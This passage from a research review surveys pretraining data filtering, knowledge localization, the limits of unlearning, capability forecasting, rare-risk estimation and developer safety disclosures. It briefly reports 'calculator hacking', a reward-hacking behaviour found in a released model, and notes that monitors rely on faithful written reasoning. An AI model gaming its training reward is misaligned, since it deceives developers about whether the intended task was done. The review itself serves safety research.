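Rathi and Radford tested two kinds of token filtering. One let the model read medical words but did not train it to predict them, and the other replaced the words with a blank marker. Under the first method, the model might still infer something about the words from their context, a risk for which Rathi and Radford cite Treutlein and colleagues' work on out-of-context reasoning. Blank markers avoid this risk but make the surrounding text less coherent.

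They measured the effect as a compute slowdown,

S = C / C₀(L),

where L is the filtered model's error in predicting medical text, C is the compute used to train it, and C₀(L) is the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. For the largest model, S was over 7,000 with blank markers and about 30 with document filtering. In other words, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

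The largest filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but not in unrelated subjects. When answering common health questions in their own words, the token-filtered models were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

The slowdown does not measure how hard it would be to teach the model medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested this on the largest models. The version with blank markers needed roughly nine times as much medical text as the document-filtered version to catch up with the unfiltered model. This is a considerable advantage for blank markers, but much smaller than the difference between slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 might suggest.

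Models trained with blank markers also learned to decline medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model, without declining many other questions. They could still distinguish medical text from other text, although they knew little about medicine. Removing a model's knowledge of a subject therefore need not prevent developers from controlling how it responds to questions about that subject.

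### Whether larger models make filtering harder

The slowdown grew with model size, which seems encouraging. But Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer facts, so a few documents the filter missed should affect them more. The two findings are compatible because the slowdown is measured against an unfiltered model of the same size. A larger filtered model may learn more from the missed documents than a smaller one and still fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart.

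Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter missed, or from a few in its prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so their experiments can't show whether the trend reverses in models as large as the leading ones.

Filtering became much less effective when the researchers deliberately added a small number of wrong labels. A stricter threshold partly made up for a poor classifier, but it also removed more useful text.

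Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only tokens that are about medicine, but the developer wants to remove tokens that make the model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that these can differ and that the classifier might miss some influential tokens.

Their models were still trained on plenty of biology, yet they scored near chance on the medical exams. This is modest evidence that knowledge of a related subject does not automatically restore knowledge of a deleted one. But models of this size reason poorly, and the researchers did not select questions that could be answered by reasoning from the remaining text. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they mostly tested recall.

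### Confining knowledge so that developers can delete it

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that tolerates classifier errors. They point out that to catch 98% of its target documents, O'Brien and colleagues' filter had to flag so many others that only 44% of the flagged documents were targets. Their alternative, knowledge localization, keeps the unwanted documents in training but tries to confine what the model learns from them to a small set of parameters, which the developer later deletes.

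During training, documents that the classifier confidently labels as unwanted update only the reserved parameters. For documents confidently labelled as harmless, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Documents without a confident label update the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The researchers expected that once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise, they would also absorb most of what the model learned from unwanted documents that the classifier had missed. They tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and leaving some of the Spanish text unlabelled. In one run, the final model learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, or about 0.7%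 as many. This percentage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and measured how many steps of further training it needed to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. The model needed 350 steps after knowledge localization, compared with 50 after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. It also needed 350 steps when all articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment were removed from the training data, and 325 when only the articles labelled as biology were removed.

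Knowledge localization therefore lasted as long as the strict filter and preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Shilov and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because their models were far smaller than leading ones and they measured only how well the models predicted text.

Their results do not show whether the method prevents a model from re-deriving dangerous facts. An unlabelled Spanish story resembles the labelled ones, which may be why the reserved parameters absorb it. Harmless documents that imply a dangerous fact only when combined may not resemble anything labelled as dangerous. The rest of the model would then probably learn from them as usual, and deleting the reserved parameters would leave that knowledge in place.

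### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering gives a model no guidance about the deleted subject, so what the model can do there depends on what it learns from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) addresses this more directly by using some of the deleted documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text.

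The models had between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters and were trained without the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the original training text. The suppression steps used only the most medical quarter of the removed text, but they made the models worse at predicting medical papers and answering medical questions from other sources. The models also got worse at biology, though less than at medicine.

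At the largest size, the suppressed model needed 20.36 times as much medical text as a model with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the smallest size, the ratio was 3.05. The ratio for token filtering was 2.16 at the largest size. This is a much smaller advantage over document filtering than Rathi and Radford found, although the two studies used different settings.

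The suppressed model caught up after only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining, and the filtered model after only 0.10 million. But O'Brien and colleagues' models still resisted after about 300 million tokens.

Much of this difference may come from what the researchers measured. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict them better, long before it learns enough facts to answer hard questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer tests, the suppressed models remained worse than the filtered ones at medical questions even after catching up at predicting medical papers. The number of tokens a safeguard lasts therefore means little without knowing which test was used.

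Glarou and Jaggi also caution that their results may not extend to larger models or dangerous subjects. They did not test whether the models could recover medical conclusions by reasoning. They measured the probability the models assigned to medical text and correct answers, which mainly reflects recall and any silent inference during training.

### Can removed knowledge return?

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that removing knowledge cannot by itself prevent a model from using it. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which a model can derive from the axioms. In their example, anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

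Suppose a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. A user can describe a big striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers under any name the user chooses. Removing "big," "striped" and "cat" as well would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

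The argument applies even to perfect filtering. No removal method can do better than never training on the unwanted documents, and a model trained that way can still understand the description. Shumailov and colleagues add that it isn't always obvious what a model will be able to infer from harmless knowledge. A developer who cannot foresee a dangerous inference will not know which harmless knowledge makes it possible.

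When O'Brien and colleagues put summaries in the prompt, their filtered models readily used information they had never learned, which partly supports the argument. But *UnUnlearning* does not test how much information a user has to supply. Removal offers much less protection if the model can work out the rest from a short description. The model adds little if the user must provide nearly the whole answer, and O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can also use without a model.

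Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, express a related limit mathematically. If a model is trained only on safe documents chosen independently of a random sample of harmful documents D_H, the mutual information I(D_H; Θ) between that sample and the model's weights Θ is zero, meaning that neither reveals anything about the other. The safe documents may still have taught the model a good deal about the harmful task, just as a student who has never seen a set of quiz questions about capital cities may answer them all after reading an atlas.

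Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between removal and suppression, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) treats as separate goals. O'Brien and colleagues have good evidence that filtering removes some facts, while Shumailov and colleagues' objection is about what the model can still produce.

### Is removal still worthwhile?

Siddiqui and colleagues warn that models may rebuild deleted knowledge, and accept that this makes an absolute guarantee very hard to give. They conclude that developers should deal with composition mainly at the level of the whole system, by checking prompts, answers, written reasoning and tool use.

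Checks on prompts and answers have an important advantage over filtering the training data, because they apply to the finished combination, wherever its parts came from. They must still detect that the combination is harmful, and the image filters in *TwoHamsters* missed many unsafe pictures. Shumailov and colleagues also doubt that such checks can be complete, since the meaning of a request depends on its context.

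Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's checks, so Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the strongest protection for these models. But composition weakens this kind of control the most. Developers of open-weight models can make compositional harm more difficult, but they cannot reliably prevent it.

Siddiqui and colleagues also argue that making a capability harder to bring out is valuable even if a very well-resourced opponent could still recover it, because most people who might misuse a model have limited resources. This is their response to the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning.

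The experiments with filtered text support this reply when the danger lies in specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues removed such facts without noticeably reducing the model's general ability, and reteaching them took both text and computing. The reply is less convincing for conclusions that a capable model can work out from ordinary knowledge, because a user might only need to ask for them. The central factual question in the dispute is how often dangerous conclusions are of this kind, which none of these experiments measured.

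Filtering could also make other safeguards more effective. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without stored knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length in writing, which would give an automatic monitor more evidence of what the user wanted. This helps only if a monitor is present and the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing.

A model's ability to use supplied information could even help developers who keep control of their models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users, such as vetted scientists, access to a database of the deleted material, but not anyone else. Alternatively, with Shilov and colleagues' method, a developer can train a complete model for trusted users, then delete the reserved parameters to make a restricted version for the public without a second training run.

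### What developers have disclosed

Several leading developers filter dangerous material from their pretraining data but have published few details. OpenAI filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", for the open-weight model it released in 2025, according to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI has also indicated that it used some filtering for GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues found similar statements from other developers, but none specified what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

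Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who proposed the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune that companies avoid describing their pretraining data because of competition and concerns about copyright. Academic and nonprofit groups are freer to publish but can seldom afford to train large models. As a result, the most detailed public evidence comes from small models, and companies keep most of the evidence about large ones private.

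Anthropic has published numerical results from one experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25), which the researchers report as a 33% reduction. They found no significant loss in the harmless abilities they tested.

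The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above guessing, so it had little measurable knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues describe it only as medium-sized, which makes it hard to judge how the result would apply to Anthropic's released models. They also left open how much of the lost ability the filtered model could regain through further training or from information in the prompt. Their multiple-choice questions did not test whether it could re-derive what the filter had removed.

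The experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. The classifier that performed best on artificial test documents did not help as a second check on real ones. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

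In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering training data was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. According to Wei, removing only information directly relevant to weapons had a fairly small effect, and removing enough to make a model unhelpful for building them would probably have made it much less useful for science. Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models use tools to do more of their own research. Anthropic relies instead on classifiers that check how people use its models.

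Wei's explanation fits the view that dangerous knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary science. But Wei gave no figures or details of the filters, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's models re-derived the removed information, recalled it from documents the filters missed, or found it with tools. The right response depends on which of these happened, because a better filter would help with missed documents but would not stop a model from drawing dangerous conclusions from text the developer wants to keep.

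## Forecasts and capability evaluations

If developers cannot be sure that a filter has prevented a capability, they can try to forecast it before training ends or test for it afterwards. A forecast leaves more time to prepare safeguards, but most published methods forecast a benchmark score, so somebody must first name the capability and write test questions for it.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

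The usual way to forecast a score is to train a series of small models, plot their scores against the computing used to train them, and extend the curve. Many researchers do this in two stages. They predict how well the larger model will predict text, then convert that into a benchmark score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors in the two stages compound, and they fit the score directly:

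−log Q = A / C^α.

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

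Other researchers have found scores less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. More flexible curves help somewhat. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks, with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

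A curve fitted to one family of models may also fail on another. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to 12 versions of Llama 2, with average errors between 0.7 and 3.7 points on three kinds of task. The same curves underestimated the score of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by 26 points on common-sense questions.

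Extrapolation is hardest when every small model scores near zero, because developers can't tell from those scores at what scale performance will start to rise. They often face this problem when the capability they are worried about requires a difficult combination of skills.

### The dispute over emergent capabilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described many abilities that were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. They called these abilities emergent. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the abruptness might come from how researchers scored the models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer's team showed that apparent jumps in accuracy could turn into smooth curves when researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead.

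A pass mark can make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a benchmark that reports only how often a model's underlying score Z exceeds a threshold τ, or P(Z > τ). If Z rises steadily from just below τ to just above it, the reported result can jump from 0% to 100%.

Later experiments showed that scoring does not explain every jump. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) still found sudden improvement on two standard benchmarks when measuring the probability of the correct answer. In the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied, this probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints.

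In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that chance explains part of the disagreement over whether capabilities appear gradually or suddenly. They trained small models on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating each experiment with hundreds of random starting points. At some sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As size increased, the proportion of successful models grew gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump.

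Zhao, Qin and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure of error. They found two groups again after resetting the last layer in 80 versions of a small public language model and training each version further. A larger model from the same family learned the task reliably.

The evidence now suggests that some apparent jumps in capability result from how performance is scored, while others are real changes in the model. The model size at which a real jump occurs can depend on chance, so a good forecast would give the probability that a particular training run will produce a capability and the expected score if it does.

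A capability can also be unexpected without appearing suddenly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that people use "emergent" both for sharp improvements and for abilities that nobody specifically trained the model to have. Compositional harm is emergent in the second sense. Smoother scoring doesn't help identify a harmful combination that nobody has thought to test for.

### Making hard tasks easier for small models

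Snell and colleagues tried to forecast a jump using only models that had not yet made it. They fine-tuned small models on a task with varying amounts of data, and found that more data moved the jump towards weaker models. They described the shift as

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the level of text-prediction error at which the ability appears. The constants k, α and c come from the experiments. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

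On four benchmarks, the forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true value of E. Depending on the benchmark, the method worked for models trained with 1.9 to 4.3 times as much compute as the models used to make the forecast. Snell and colleagues caution that the method may work less well for agents that must combine many skills, because fine-tuning on one narrow task may not improve all of them.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the questions easier instead. They gave small models part of a worked solution, such as its opening lines or the full text with some words hidden. Scores rose smoothly as the hints became more complete, even for models that scored near zero without help. The researchers then fitted one curve to model size and hint level together:

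score = max(F, L + (U − L) · σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃)).

Here c is the logarithm of training compute or model size, H is the hint level, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. F is a floor, L and U set the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped part, and the β terms are fitted constants. Setting H = 0 gives the forecast for a model without hints.

In the most ambitious test, the researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many. A stronger model that had seen the solution gave the small models hints by influencing their choice of each word. The large model scored 25.9%. The forecast was within 3 points of this score, while an ordinary extrapolation was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

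Random variation between models also affected the GSM8K forecasts. Their average error was 3.3 points when most training budgets had several models with different random starting points, but 10.2 points when each budget had only the original model.

Hints suit tasks with several steps because a worked solution also shows how the steps fit together. But the method requires an existing solution, so it cannot reveal a combination that nobody has identified. Writing a solution to a dangerous task could also create a risk. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety tests, but they recommend doing so.

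### Inferring scores from existing models

Developers can also use the scores of models that already exist. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the possible scores were available. They filled the gaps with a formula that, leaving aside some rescaling, is

logit(s) ≈ g + a + b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

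where s is a model's score on a benchmark and logit is a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The constant g is an overall level, a describes the model's general strength, and b describes the benchmark's difficulty. Each u measures one of the model's particular strengths, and the matching v measures how much the benchmark depends on it.

The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points. A stricter test on 27 newer models used only data from models released earlier, plus a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

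In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to predict a general measure of the best available models' ability, then used that measure to predict their benchmark scores. When they tested this on past models, the typical error was 8.2 points when the general measure was a summary of benchmark results, and 9.5 points when it was a rating based on users' votes.

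These methods can forecast performance on a combined task if other models have already attempted it. If no benchmark covers the combination, a developer has to estimate performance from scores on the parts.

### How errors in the parts grow

Suppose a task has five independent parts and a model must succeed at all of them. If it succeeds at each part 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.90⁵, or 59%, of the time. At 85% per part, it completes the task 44% of the time, and at 95%, 77%. An error of 5 points is normal even for good forecasts, so a developer who predicts 90% for each part can know only that the model will probably complete the whole task between 44% and 77% of the time.

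When all five parts are near 90%, an error of one point in the same direction in each changes the result by about 5 × 0.90⁴, or 3.3 points. Errors of 5 points in the same direction therefore change it by about 16 points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical error of 5 points in each part produces a typical error of about 7 points in the result.

Forecasts of the five parts are quite likely to err in the same direction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on shared benchmarks, so a forecaster who underestimates a model's general ability will probably underestimate all five parts.

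Success on different parts may also be correlated. If the same attempts fail at every part, perhaps because they involve an unusually hard case, all the other attempts complete the whole task. If no attempt fails at more than one part, the failure rate for the whole task is the sum of the failure rates for the parts. The table shows both extremes, and a case in which the parts are independent but the model detects each failure and can retry that part once.

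| Success at each part | Failures never coincide | Independent parts | Failures always coincide | Independent, with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 25% | 44% | 85% | 89% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% | 99% |

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but which column applies depends on whether a single model's failures fall on the same attempts. A developer can't learn that from correlations between benchmarks and has to watch the model attempt the whole task.

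The retry column matters for agents because they can often check their work. A model that succeeds at each part 90% of the time would fail the whole task 41% of the time without retries, but only 5% of the time with them. A developer who tests each part once could badly underestimate what the model can do. The developer could also overestimate it, because the calculation is valid only if the model can combine the parts, and some language models that knew two facts perfectly could not combine them.

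### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

A forecast can also be about how often a model will do something after release. Tests typically use hundreds or thousands of requests, while popular models answer billions. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly find none, but a million requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

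Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated for each test request the probability p that it would produce the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at the riskiest requests. If Q(n) is the value of p that only one request in n exceeds, their method assumes that

−log(−log Q(n))

rises in a straight line with log n when n is large. They fitted the line to the ten riskiest test requests and extended it to larger numbers.

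When the forecasting method used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the misuse settings tested, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasting method can cover a harmful combination if a judge can recognise it in the output. But it assumes that test requests and later requests are of the same kind, so it will miss a combination that only later users think to ask for.

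In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made tests more realistic by using real conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying details, had a new model write the next answer, and measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. In the categories that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was correct in 92% of cases and the prompts in 54%.

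Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a way of earning reward in training without doing what the developer intended. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

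Unlike the other forecasting methods, this one includes a search for behaviours that nobody has named. An automated check of the simulated answers would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. This is encouraging for finding unforeseen combinations, because real conversations bring together subjects that a test writer might not think to combine. But the check can find only behaviours that earlier users' conversations bring out and that the automated judge flags as harmful. The researchers set their detection threshold at about 0.003%, so a behaviour could occur nearly 30 times in every million answers and go undetected.

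### Tracing outputs to training data

Researchers can also start from an output and look for the training examples responsible for it. The classical method, influence functions, estimates how the output would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight in training. This requires too much computing for very large models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore searches for training passages that resemble the output, which takes much less computing but does not measure whether those passages caused the output.

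The most direct way to check whether particular training examples caused a capability is to retrain the model without them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this to study how language models learn grammar from indirect evidence, using about 5,700 GPU-hours for the retraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of tracing capabilities to training data is explanation, and that the examples with the most influence in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train on next.

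Tracing starts from an output, so it cannot forecast a combination that no model has yet produced. Once a model has produced one, a search for similar training passages could still easily miss the harmless parts. For a portrait with a demeaning caption, the search might find other demeaning captions instead of the ordinary pictures and sentences the model learned each part from. Removing any one of those ordinary examples would also change very little, because thousands of others contain the same concept. With enough computing power, researchers could remove whole groups of examples and retrain, which would test Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that their image models built unsafe pictures from safe ones.

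### Which dangers developers test for

Companies that train the most capable models publish safety frameworks that describe the dangers they test for and system cards that report results for individual models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a danger under the framework only if there is a plausible route to such harm and a way to measure the relevant capability.

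This approach starts with a harm and works back to the skills that could cause it, so it can include combinations of harmless skills if somebody foresees the result. A demeaning caption is far too mild to meet the threshold, although OpenAI says its wider safety measures also address less severe harms.

Capability thresholds can describe whole tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treated the models as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, and without step-by-step human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. A model that could do each step but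 needed a person to connect them would not meet this description.

Developers can run such a task from beginning to end on simulated computer networks, but this is expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's test costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model.

Nobody can responsibly test whether a model can help build a biological weapon by having it do so, and the law similarly prevents most developers from testing image models for child sexual abuse material. In biology, developers have to test parts of the task instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and provide operational support on others. These results are a good reason for safeguards, but using them to estimate success at a complete attack involves the same uncertainty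 as in the five-part example.

Developers also compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. The comparison is reasonable because benchmark scores are strongly correlated, but a model that is weaker overall may still be better at combining particular concepts.

These assessments can change after release. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

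### How hard testers try

A test result also depends on elicitation, which includes the tools and instructions given to the model. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the real software problems in the test. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2% with more elaborate tools and instructions. The researchers therefore published two forecasts for January 2026, 54% for simple set-ups and 87% for the best ones.

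The *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests that approximate what a capable adversary could get from the model, using the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Safeguards can otherwise hide a capability. For example, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners. Only Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Testing Fable 5 alone would show how well those safeguards work but could miss capabilities of the underlying model.

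Even strong elicitation can use only the techniques known at the time. Image generators that failed with ordinary prompts produced the requested combination of concepts when researchers changed the models' internal representations. A better technique could similarly reveal abilities that testers had concluded a language model lacked.

### Why a failed attempt does not prove absence

Testers can easily miss a capability that a model shows only occasionally. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so after 300 failures a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. At $3,000 to $5,000 per attempt, 300 attempts on the simulated networks would cost about $900,000 to $1.5 million.

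In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, repeating each one 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on this measure, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

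They also found a cheaper way to estimate such small probabilities. They sampled answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then corrected for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the altered model's. With 500 samples, this method could estimate risks of about one in 10,000. But harmless changes in wording sometimes changed the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one request is weak evidence that a similar one is low-risk.

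A model can still succeed at a task after more training, however many times it has failed. Qu's small language model failed thousands of times to combine two operations, but often succeeded after reinforcement learning. Even thorough tests of an open-weight model therefore cannot show what later versions will be able to do.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks.

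The Code addresses unforeseen capabilities more directly than most safety rules. It requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, as well as tests for known dangers. It also requires enough elicitation to match what people who misuse the model could realistically achieve. These requirements make harmful combinations more likely to be found, but no existing method finds all of them.

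California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Developers largely choose their own tests. The law also defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, so a developer's duty to assess a combination is weakest when nobody could reasonably have predicted it.

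Developers in California must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Such reports could alert other developers to a dangerous combination that every forecast and test had missed, but only after it had led to an incident.
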